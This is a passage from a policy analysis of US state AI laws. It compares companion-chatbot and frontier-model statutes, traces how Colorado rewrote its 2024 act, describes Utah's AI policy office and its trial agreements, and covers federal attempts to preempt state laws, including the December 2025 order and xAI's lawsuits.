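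Counts from the same source are safer to compare. Brennen counted 121 new AI laws by July 1, 2025, and 109 a year later, a modest decline. The number of states with a new AI law fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29, although ten of the 21 states without one were still in session.

### How many laws regulate AI companies

Most of these laws impose no duties on AI companies. Of the 136 laws MultiState counted, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or share them. Another 19 applied only to government, and 26 imposed no duties on anyone. The other 26 imposed duties on private developers or deployers of AI, a deployer being any business that uses it.

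*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, repeats this number and describes the 26 as laws that "directly regulated AI companies". That description is too broad. MultiState's list includes a California law that requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a human, and a Nevada law that stops utilities from leaving some shutdown decisions to AI. Only ten of the 26 appear under its headings for developers, and one of those mainly bars nonhumans from using the title of nurse.

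Hayden separately counted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, of which 33, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers. But MultiState's 26 laws from 2025 alone come from 13 states, so Hayden must have used a narrower test. Either way, the number is in the dozens.

Any particular company has to deal with even fewer laws. A developer of the largest models faces three state laws on catastrophic risk, and a companion chatbot company faces about a dozen on companion chatbots, plus whatever applies to health, privacy or advertising. Gluck and Fryc later counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Brennen found that 14 had become law by July. In September, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) listed only ten from 2026, plus the two from 2025, in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Brennen's wider category of "companion-chatbot or similar laws"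 probably explains the difference.

### Twelve chatbot laws with different definitions

Two other lawyers, Eichen and Leong, examined the same twelve states' laws in *Chatbot laws* (2026) and concluded that they are "more alike than they are different". All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Ten add protections for minors, usually against sexual content and manipulation.

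The definitions vary more, and they determine whether a company has any duties. The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes definitions based on what a chatbot can do, as in California, from those based on how it behaves, as in New York. Some federal and state proposals base the definition on how a company designs or markets the chatbot. Colorado's law covers conversational chatbots more generally.

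| | California SB 243 | New York's 2025 law | Colorado HB 1263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those capable of a social relationship with the user | Those that, for example, remember the user and start emotional conversations | Those that simulate human conversation by text, audio or video |
| AI notice | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for minors | Every three hours for all users | Required for all users |
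| Minors | Break reminders and measures against sexual content | No special rules | Special protections; companies must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
| Suicide risk | Crisis protocol | Crisis protocol | Crisis protocol, with further steps for repeated or severe signs |
| Claims to be a professional | Covered by a separate law on health care | No rule in this law | No posing as, for example, a health care provider, dietitian or lawyer |
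| Enforcement | Users can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general has proposed detailed rules |

A start-up might make a language-learning app with a character who remembers earlier lessons. New York's law probably does not cover the app if the character never brings up the student's feelings. Whether California's law covers it depends on whether the character could sustain a social relationship, which is difficult to judge from the code. Colorado's wording seems to cover the app unless one of the exceptions for narrow uses applies. The start-up would need a lawyer to find out whether it had to do anything, even though the three laws impose similar duties.

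Specialists can disagree about these definitions too. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut among the states with the broadest wording, along with Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Eichen and Leong name only the other four.

One unusual state law can be harder for a company to handle than ten similar ones. A company that meets the strictest reminder interval meets the others, and it can write one crisis protocol that satisfies every state, though it would have to reconcile Oregon's "clinical best practices" with Hawaii's "evidence-based methods". Connecticut's rule for minors is much harder to handle. It forbids offering them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, while most states require reasonable measures to prevent them. Since developers can't rule out every bad reply in advance, a company might decide to exclude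 minors in Connecticut.

### Three frontier-model laws with a common core

The laws on the most capable models are more alike. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

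New York's legislature had passed its bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments and signed it in December. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that the amendments brought it closer to California's law, though some differences remain. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the result as an alternative to a patchwork, because the New York law "harmonizes directly with existing rules".

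New York adopted much of California's approach before any developer had complied with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The two states were therefore agreeing on a text without results to learn from. A governor can still reasonably decide that consistency with California is worth more than a slightly better clause. But if the framework requirement produces vague documents, both states will have the same problem.

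Illinois kept the shared core provisions and added annual outside audits, starting in 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar state bills but endorsed this one. According to Engine, OpenAI called the approach a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

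States probably agreed more easily on frontier models because those laws affect only a few companies, which all deal with the same few states. Chatbot laws affect many more businesses, and legislators in a dozen states wanted to respond in their own way to a local tragedy or an attorney general's objection. Illinois's audits also seem a more promising way to differ than a new definition, because a developer can keep one framework for all three states and legislators in the other two can see whether the audits find anything.

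### Which legislatures act

If diffusion were strong, a state should be more likely to pass an AI law after its neighbors do. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, using NCSL data on 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. Their main model estimates which conditions made a state more likely to pass its first AI law in a given year, and each state leaves the data after passing one.

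Parinandi and colleagues found that AI laws in neighboring or politically similar states had no significant effect on whether a state passed one, and neither did legislative professionalism. States with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to pass a law, while higher unemployment and inflation made one less likely. The researchers suggest that legislators didn't want to seem indifferent to jobs when voters were worried about the economy.

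These results are fairly weak evidence against diffusion. With so few laws, the estimates are imprecise, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect of professionalism. The model also treats any earlier AI law in a neighboring state as the same event, so it couldn't show whether a state had copied a particular clause. The inflation result is particularly doubtful because Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Anything else that changed nationally that year could explain the result. In 2020, for example, unemployment jumped and the pandemic disrupted legislative sessions.

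Kim found that bills were more likely to pass when the sponsor's party controlled the legislature and the governor's office. Passage was also more likely with more cosponsors, more technology jobs in the state and greater institutional capacity. It was less likely in states with larger economies. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Parinandi and colleagues' findings, because a big state can pass more AI laws overall while rejecting a larger share of its bills. New York considered 76 bills in the five most common AI topics in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*.

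Both Republican and Democratic states pass AI laws. Winters and Weiland found that 62% of the AI laws signed by August 2025 came from states Donald Trump had won in 2024. As they argue, this rebuts the idea that a few Democratic states dominate AI policy. It doesn't show that Republican states were more active, though, because Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62%. In 2026, Brennen counted chatbot laws in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Republican-backed bills more often had strong age verification and parental oversight, so companies may have to build different features depending on which party backed the law.

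### What the patchwork costs

Engine argues that inconsistent state laws hurt start-ups most, because a start-up with customers across the country may have to follow different rules in each state. Jones, writing for CCIA, says that differences in definitions and enforcement standards also raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty. Neither estimates the cost in dollars.

Engine's account also needs checking against the statutes. Engine calls Oregon's chatbot law the first that lets individuals sue, but California's SB 243 already did. It also lists Tennessee's SB 1493 as a new law that makes it a serious felony to train AI to provide emotional support. Such a law would be by far the most extreme part of the patchwork, yet Tobey and colleagues don't include it among their twelve.

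Hayden replies that the laws are few and reflect a consensus about safety and transparency. Winters and Weiland make a similar case, citing a July 2025 list of 56 bills that would regulate private companies' use of AI generally, of which only six had passed. Winters later cowrote the People-First Chatbot Bill and so has a stake in states staying free to legislate, just as CCIA's members have a stake in a single national rule.

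The reply is right about the number of bills, but even a few laws can be expensive for companies. A single California law can bind nearly every national company. Companies also have to pay for legal review. If a lawyer charges $10,000 to check a chatbot against each state's law and suggest changes, twelve laws would cost $120,000, and nearly as much even if they all turned out to require the same thing. OpenAI could easily afford that, but the same money could pay for an engineer at a company with five employees.

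Legislators could avoid much of that expense by using the same definitions and thresholds in every state, so that a company could find out once whether the laws covered it. States could still impose different duties where there is real doubt about what works, such as requiring hourly reminders in one state and none in another.

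## Learning from laws already passed

A legislature that can't settle a question before it votes can write the law to help answer it later. The simplest way is a delayed effective date, which leaves time to correct the text before anyone has to obey it. An expiry clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators can also order a review after a year or two, or require companies to report data to the state. In a supervised trial, a company gets temporary relief from a rule and gives the state information about its product in return.

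A law can require someone to collect evidence through a reporting duty or a trial. If it includes only a delay or an expiry clause, legislators may know no more when the date arrives than when they chose it. Colorado relied mostly on delay for its 2024 AI law, while Utah set up an office to run trials.

### Colorado passes a law and reopens it

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make consequential decisions such as who gets a loan, a job or medical care. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring tool ranking applicants lower because of their age. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) describes the main duties. Developers had to tell their business customers how they had trained a system, document the risk of discrimination, and report any significant risk they discovered to the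 attorney general. Businesses that used the systems had to adopt risk-management policies, review the systems every year, tell people when AI was making a consequential decision about them, and offer an appeal.

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's author, had worked with Connecticut's Senator Maroney so that both states would pass identical laws. Shortly before the final votes in Colorado, Connecticut's governor promised to veto his state's bill. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force, while the attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, which passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22.

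Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". In his signing letter, he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could deter competition. The law was set to take effect on February 1, 2026, and Polis asked industry and others to use the time before then to "fine tune the provisions" (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024).

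The fine-tuning started within a month, when Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a letter in June listing changes to consider, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). The changes included a narrower definition of AI and a return from advance disclosure to ordinary enforcement by the attorney general. The letter gave companies good reason to put off complying, since even the law's author expected to change it.

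### What the task force agreed on

In a separate 2024 act, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) turned an existing task force on facial recognition into the AI Impact Task Force. Its 26 members included Rodriguez as chair, three other legislators and several lobbyists. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Ten of the 13 presentations in October came from companies, an investment firm or a trade association. The list of meetings in the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) includes experts on legal definitions and on other states' bills, but no study of AI systems already making decisions about Coloradans.

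The task force sorted the proposed changes by how hard it would be to agree on them. Members apparently agreed on only "a handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report doesn't identify. On some others, they shared a concern but hadn't agreed on wording. For example, they agreed that the law should define consequential decisions more precisely, without leaving out uses that significantly affect consumers and workers.

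Some changes depended on one another. Members who disliked a proposal to change what companies had to tell the attorney general might accept it if the rules on what companies told consumers changed too. On seven issues, including whether developers and users of AI should have a duty of care at all, the members disagreed so firmly that they made no substantive recommendation.

This record of what interest groups would accept was more useful to a negotiator than Kentucky's list of restated testimony, because Rodriguez could see which clauses he would have to trade together. But members who disagreed about whether the law would drive companies away, or whether a weaker law would leave people unprotected, got no new evidence from it.

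### A failed rewrite and a second group

Rodriguez introduced a rewrite, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, about ten days before the session ended, and acknowledged that it was far from finished. Technology companies and venture capitalists criticized it immediately, and it died on the last day. Legislators tried again in a six-day special session in August. Competing rewrites failed, largely over who would be liable for a discriminatory decision. The legislature passed only a delay to June 30, 2026, in a bill titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems".

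Supporters of the delay expected it to improve the law. TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter to the governor and legislators, argued that a short pause would let them make changes deliberately instead of rushing. But the legislature had already had 15 months since the signing, and that had not been enough.

In October Polis convened a second working group with a different make-up. It had 19 voting members, a professional facilitator, and no legislators or lobbyists. Only five of its members had served on the first group. The group met behind closed doors, and on March 17, 2026, Polis announced that it had agreed unanimously on a framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

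It is hard to say which change made the difference. Privacy makes it easier to concede a point, and the facilitator may have helped. The members also had three and a half months before companies would have to obey a law they had spent two years attacking. Outside pressure had also grown. The Trump administration had criticized the law, and critics blamed it for the software company Palantir's decision in February to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

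### What the 2026 session enacted

Legislators introduced the new bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). At the Senate committee hearing on May 5, 12 witnesses supported the bill, 10 asked for amendments and one, the working group's facilitator, was neutral. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists nobody against it. Those asking for amendments included Consumer Reports and Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a member of the group that had unanimously endorsed the framework.

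The act replaces the 2024 provisions with rules on "automated decision-making technology". This includes any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking or recommendation to help decide something about a person. The rules apply when this output materially influences a decision on education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. From January 1, 2027, developers must give their customers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. A business that uses the system must tell people that it does. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

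The act has no duty of reasonable care and requires no risk-management programs or impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) points out. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) settles all seven issues on which the first task force had firmly disagreed:

| Firm disagreement in February 2025 | 2026 act |
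|---|---|
| How much AI must contribute to a decision for the law to apply | It must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome |
| Duty of care | None |
| Exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees | No general exemption by size |
| Time to fix a violation before the state sues | 60 days if a fix is possible, until 2030; the attorney general can skip it for knowing or repeated violations |
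| Trade secrets | Companies can withhold them but must say that they have withheld something |
| Right to appeal | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Attorney general's rules and the law's starting date | Rules due by January 1, 2027, when the duties begin |

### What Colorado learned by waiting

Most of these answers came from bargaining. The working group proposed giving companies 90 days to fix a violation and the legislature enacted 60, but neither had data on how long companies need. In the special session, legislators had fought over a bill that could have made a developer and its customer each liable for the full damages. The 2026 act divides the damages between them according to fault. That may well be fairer, but legislators could have thought of it in 2024.

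The clearest case of learning concerned the state's own computer systems. When the legislature passed the 2024 act, its fiscal analysts assumed that the act didn't clearly apply to any existing state system, because most programs that decide eligibility for benefits follow fixed rules written by people. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) explains that they had to revise this assumption by September 2025 because software companies had added generative AI to products that agencies already used. The state's IT office was cataloging these products and assessing their risks, and agencies disagreed about which ones the law covered. The courts concluded that it applied to a system that gives people on probation a risk score. They requested seven full-time positions to comply and received one half-time position.

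The agencies did this work because they expected to have to obey the law, so the approaching deadline prompted it more than the delay did. Some of the work may also be out of date. The 2026 act doesn't list probation as a covered subject, and its new definition of the technology seems broad enough to include some of the rule-based benefits programs that the analysts set aside in 2024.

Private companies probably made similar inventories, but they didn't have to show them to anyone. The 2024 act would have made developers report discrimination risks to the attorney general, but it was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Both sides spent two years making predictions about the law, but nobody knows whether its impact assessments would have caught discriminatory systems or mostly produced paperwork, as companies feared.

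Delay still has a reasonable defense, since it spares companies from paying to comply with rules that are about to change and lets legislators watch other states. Polis told the second group to look at other states' laws, including California's. But a state learns little by watching if the others are waiting too, and broad AI bills had already failed in Connecticut and Virginia. Meanwhile, people turned down by an algorithm for a job or an apartment had no right under the act to an explanation. They will have waited more than two and a half years between the signing of the first law and the date the second takes effect. A federal court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could postpone enforcement further.

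Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead of my time." Colorado could have tested that view by applying the full 2024 duties only to hiring at first, starting in February 2026. The attorney general would then have had some notices from developers to read before the legislature rewrote the rest of the law.

### Two reports and then none

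The new act requires only limited evidence. From January 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators every year on how many cases the office has filed and finished, how many companies got time to fix a violation, and how many of those failed to fix it. But this requirement is in the same subsection as the 60-day period for fixing violations, and the whole subsection expires on January 1, 2030, so legislators will get only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, unless they renew the requirement. The drafters may not have intended this, since the text says "every year thereafter".

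The enforcement figures will also be hard to interpret. If Colorado's attorney general files no cases, that could mean companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. The act provides $46,190, enough to fund 40 percent of a full-time lawyer's position for one year to write the rules. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the attorney general's office will then handle complaints within its existing resources.

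A more informative report would count how often people ask for a human review and how often the reviewer changes the decision. Businesses must already keep records for three years to show that they comply, so many would have the numbers. If one lender reversed 30% of the rejections it reviewed and another reversed 1%, the attorney general would have reason to ask both why. The first lender's system may be unreliable, and the second lender's reviewers may approve whatever their system recommends.

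Evidence on costs is also scarce. In October 2026 the attorney general was still revising the draft rules, with little more than two months to go. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The request for an analysis is fair, but the Chamber's members are best placed to supply the numbers, and another year of waiting would be useful only if they were required to do so. Under Colorado law, anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication.

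### Utah tests products under agreements

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy by a law signed in March 2024 and opened it that July inside the state's commerce department, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*. The office runs a learning laboratory, described in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024). The laboratory's purposes include studying AI's risks and benefits and working with AI companies to evaluate current or proposed regulation. The office chooses the subjects on the laboratory's learning agenda. Each year before November 30, it must report its proposed agenda, its findings and any recommended bills to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee.

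This gives legislators a body whose job is to bring them findings shortly before a session, which Colorado lacked. It also lets the office pick a narrow subject, such as mental health chatbots. Its study of them led to HB 452, which the legislature passed in 2025, less than a year after the office opened. *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* (Miller, 2025) summarizes the law. Suppliers of these chatbots must disclose information to users and avoid advertising in the conversation. A company that has created a detailed policy on safeguards also gets an affirmative defense, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. This gives companies a reason to document how they protect users.

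Illinois took the opposite approach in August 2025 by prohibiting unlicensed AI therapy chatbots. The two laws would make a good comparison if someone tracked what people in each state did next, for example whether Illinois residents found a therapist, switched to a general-purpose chatbot or went without help.

**Trial agreements.** A company that worries its product may break a rule can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the agreement to specify the number and types of users, any geographic limits, the safeguards, and the relief the company gets. The relief can be a lower fine, more time to fix a violation, or a limited exemption. All other laws still apply, and the office can remove a company at any time.

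The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental wellness app for schools to offer teenagers, according to The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*. The National Law Review lists two others, with Dentacor for help in diagnosing dental conditions and with Doctronic for prescription refills. The ElizaChat trial probably contributed few results to HB 452, because the law passed so soon after the office opened. The office's research and conversations with companies must have mattered more.

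The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that it audits companies while their agreements are active, which can give the state information it would otherwise struggle to get. But only companies that want relief from existing rules have a reason to apply. A start-up offering therapy to students, for example, may accept an audit in exchange for relief from licensing laws it fears. Legislators know least about products such as popular companion apps that no existing rule prohibits, and the companies behind them gain nothing by agreeing to an audit.

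Companies also hope to influence the rules. At the office's launch, a speaker who wanted to use AI in mental health said that the more companies told the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy" (TechBuzz News, 2024). This exchange may well produce better-informed law, but the office hears most from companies seeking permission and could hear much less from people their products have harmed. The statute's annual report to legislators helps, because members can ask what the office found and who disagreed.

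A 2026 bill by Representative Paul Cutler would add a simpler option, the joint interpretation agreement. The Better Utah Institute describes it as a formal agreement among a company, the office and the relevant agency on how existing law applies to a product. Under the bill's text, the office would also list these agreements in its annual report. A state could learn a lot this way without waiving any rule. For example, if five companies ask whether a chatbot that coaches anxious students is practicing therapy, legislators would know to fix the definition of therapy.

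The office publishes findings on particular policy questions and lists its current pilots. For ElizaChat, a legislator most needs to know how often the app missed a student in danger and whether students did better than those at similar schools without it. An audit could count the missed cases, but finding out whether students did better requires a comparison group, which the statute's list of terms for an agreement doesn't mention.

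### Has anyone measured what these laws do?

No one seems to have published an evaluation of how any state AI law, including Utah's HB 452, has worked in practice. Many of the laws are too new to evaluate, and few require companies to produce the data an evaluator would need. Miller notes that none of the chatbot laws passed in 2025 requires risk assessments or audits.

Colorado's chatbot law, HB 1263, may do better. From 2027, companies must report every year to the attorney general on how they handle users who mention suicide or self-harm. The reports must also include any metrics he considers necessary to judge "the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards", according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law didn't require him to write rules, but he chose to, partly to settle what the reports should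 contain. The fiscal note for the Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026) predicts minimal extra work and no new money, so it isn't clear who will read the reports closely.

How much anyone learns will depend on the metrics, since legislators can't fairly compare companies by their counts of crisis referrals. Colorado could instead have every company run the same 1,000 scripted conversations in which a user hints at suicide, and report how many ended in a referral. Companies might tune their chatbots to the script, so the state would have to change it each year and keep part of it secret. But the state could then compare chatbots with each other and with their previous year's versions.

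## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Colorado's attorney general could finish the state's AI rules by January and still be unable to enforce them for months, because xAI and the US Justice Department have sued over the law. Federal officials have tried to displace state AI laws in several ways since 2025, including lawsuits, and these differ greatly in force. An act of Congress can cancel a state law, while a presidential order can make the law expensive for a state to keep but can't cancel it.

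### What can displace a state law

Courts recognize three ways a federal statute can preempt a state law, two of which are express and field preemption. In express preemption, the statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject, and lawyers argue about what that subject includes. In field preemption, Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state law, as with the safety of nuclear power plants. Congress has passed no comparable body of law on AI.

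Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. If Congress required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, a company that follows Washington State's hourly rule would obey both laws. But a court might strike down the hourly rule if Congress had chosen three hours to spare users from constant notices. Congress can avoid this dispute by stating whether states may set stricter rules.

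A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality laws, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A federal appeals court rejected the blanket ban in 2019 because the FCC had just given up its own authority to impose such rules. An agency's policy statement has less force than a rule, because it announces how the agency reads the law and a court can read it differently.

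The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, for example by arguing that it burdens interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California could similarly argue that it regulates chatbots offered to Californians, wherever companies build them.

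Conditions on federal grants leave a state's AI law valid, but the state loses funding if it keeps the law. Congress can attach conditions if they relate to the program's purpose, states know about them before accepting the money, and the pressure doesn't amount to coercion. An agency needs authority from Congress to add its own conditions.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. To bind anyone else, the president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and no statute lets a president cancel state AI laws. New York's companion chatbot law therefore remained fully enforceable after President Trump's December 2025 order.

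### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban exempted criminal laws, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It would probably have made California's SB 243 unenforceable until 2035.

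Supporters put the ban on state AI laws in the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving $500 million in new money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any chatbot law. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

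The vote margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. Still, forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the House version.

In November, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly supported the effort, but the leaders gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. They never published an agreed text, so nobody can say which laws it would have displaced, and state legislators who wanted to defend a chatbot law had no specific provision to argue against.

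### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump signed an executive order days later. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives federal officials these jobs:

| Task | Due | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | The department has backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
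| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently still missing in late April |
| Commerce Department: a notice denying some BEAD money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Unclear whether it has affected any state |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a policy statement on laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
| FCC: a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
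| White House advisers: a proposal for Congress | None | Published in March |

The order's child safety exemption applies only to its proposal for Congress, which may not recommend preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers or state governments' own use of AI. Legislators often describe the order as exempting child safety, but its instructions on lawsuits, the Commerce list and grants contain no such exemption. The order therefore doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a law that protects teenagers from companion chatbots, though such a law is an unlikely target politically.

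The FTC's part relies on an unusual theory of how state AI laws conflict with federal law, which prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. Under this theory, a state that makes a company change a model's truthful output is forcing the company to deceive people. In its proposed statement, the FTC warned companies that they risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Companies could therefore face a penalty from either government.

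The theory seems weak for the systems Colorado was most concerned with. A hiring tool that ranks applicants makes a prediction, and there may be no true ranking for it to distort. A company could also explain how it adjusts the ranking, and then it is hard to see who has been deceived. The FTC's example was also outdated because Colorado had already repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

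### The lawsuits

The Justice Department's first case under the order was also about Colorado. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the state's 2024 AI law before it took effect. xAI argued that the law's rules on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by making developers change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

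The department argued instead that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it both compels and authorizes discrimination by race, sex and religion (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). "Authorizes" presumably refers to a clause that let companies use AI to increase diversity among applicants or customers. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said states may not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

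No court has ruled on these arguments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27 at the parties' request, postpones the case until the state has finished its rules. xAI then has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general may not start an investigation or enforcement action until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also applies to any law passed in the 2026 session to replace the original, so it covers SB 26-189.

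The order could permanently shield early violations of the law from action by Colorado's attorney general. Suppose he adopts the rules on December 31, which gives xAI until January 28 to file, and the judge rules on April 30. Even if Colorado wins, the order would prevent the attorney general from ever acting on a violation that took place before May 15. The companies' duties begin on January 1, so a business could ignore the law for four and a half months without facing action from his office for that period.

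Lawyers disagree about whom the order protects. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, while Squire Patton Boggs describes the order as preventing enforcement in general. The order's wording supports the broader reading because it doesn't limit the ban on enforcement to xAI. The order also doesn't mention HB 1263, Colorado's chatbot law, which should take effect in January as planned.

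The attorney general's final rules were not expected until shortly before January 1, so xAI had probably not filed its request by early December. When it does, it will have to challenge SB 26-189, which does not include the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that both complaints mainly targeted. Colorado's legislators removed the disputed provisions before a court could decide whether they had to. xAI could still argue that the new notices compel speech, but the Justice Department's equal protection claim seems to have lost most of its basis.

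Minnesota banned technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued over the law on July 27, five days before it took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge also found that the public interest favored the state "steeply", but didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day.

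xAI has also sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data (Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*). One company therefore brought all three cases, so they say little about what the industry wants. Anthropic and OpenAI have each supported a state law on frontier models.

Jenner & Block suggests that the Colorado case may be the start of a federal effort to preempt state laws through litigation, after attempts in Congress failed. Litigation is slower, because a win against Colorado would apply to only one law, and others, such as Nebraska's chatbot law, would raise different questions. But a legislature with three lawyers may still drop a bill just because it can't afford to defend it in court.

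### The broadband money

BEAD is a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. Under the order, states with listed AI laws are to be ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for the part of their BEAD share left over after they have paid to build networks. For other grants, agencies are to consider funding a state that keeps its law but signs a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

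An agreement by state officials not to enforce their chatbot laws would affect some laws more than others. Only Nebraska's attorney general can sue under LB 1185, so a promise not to enforce it would in effect suspend its rules. California's SB 243 lets users sue, and an agreement with state officials presumably wouldn't stop a family from going to court.

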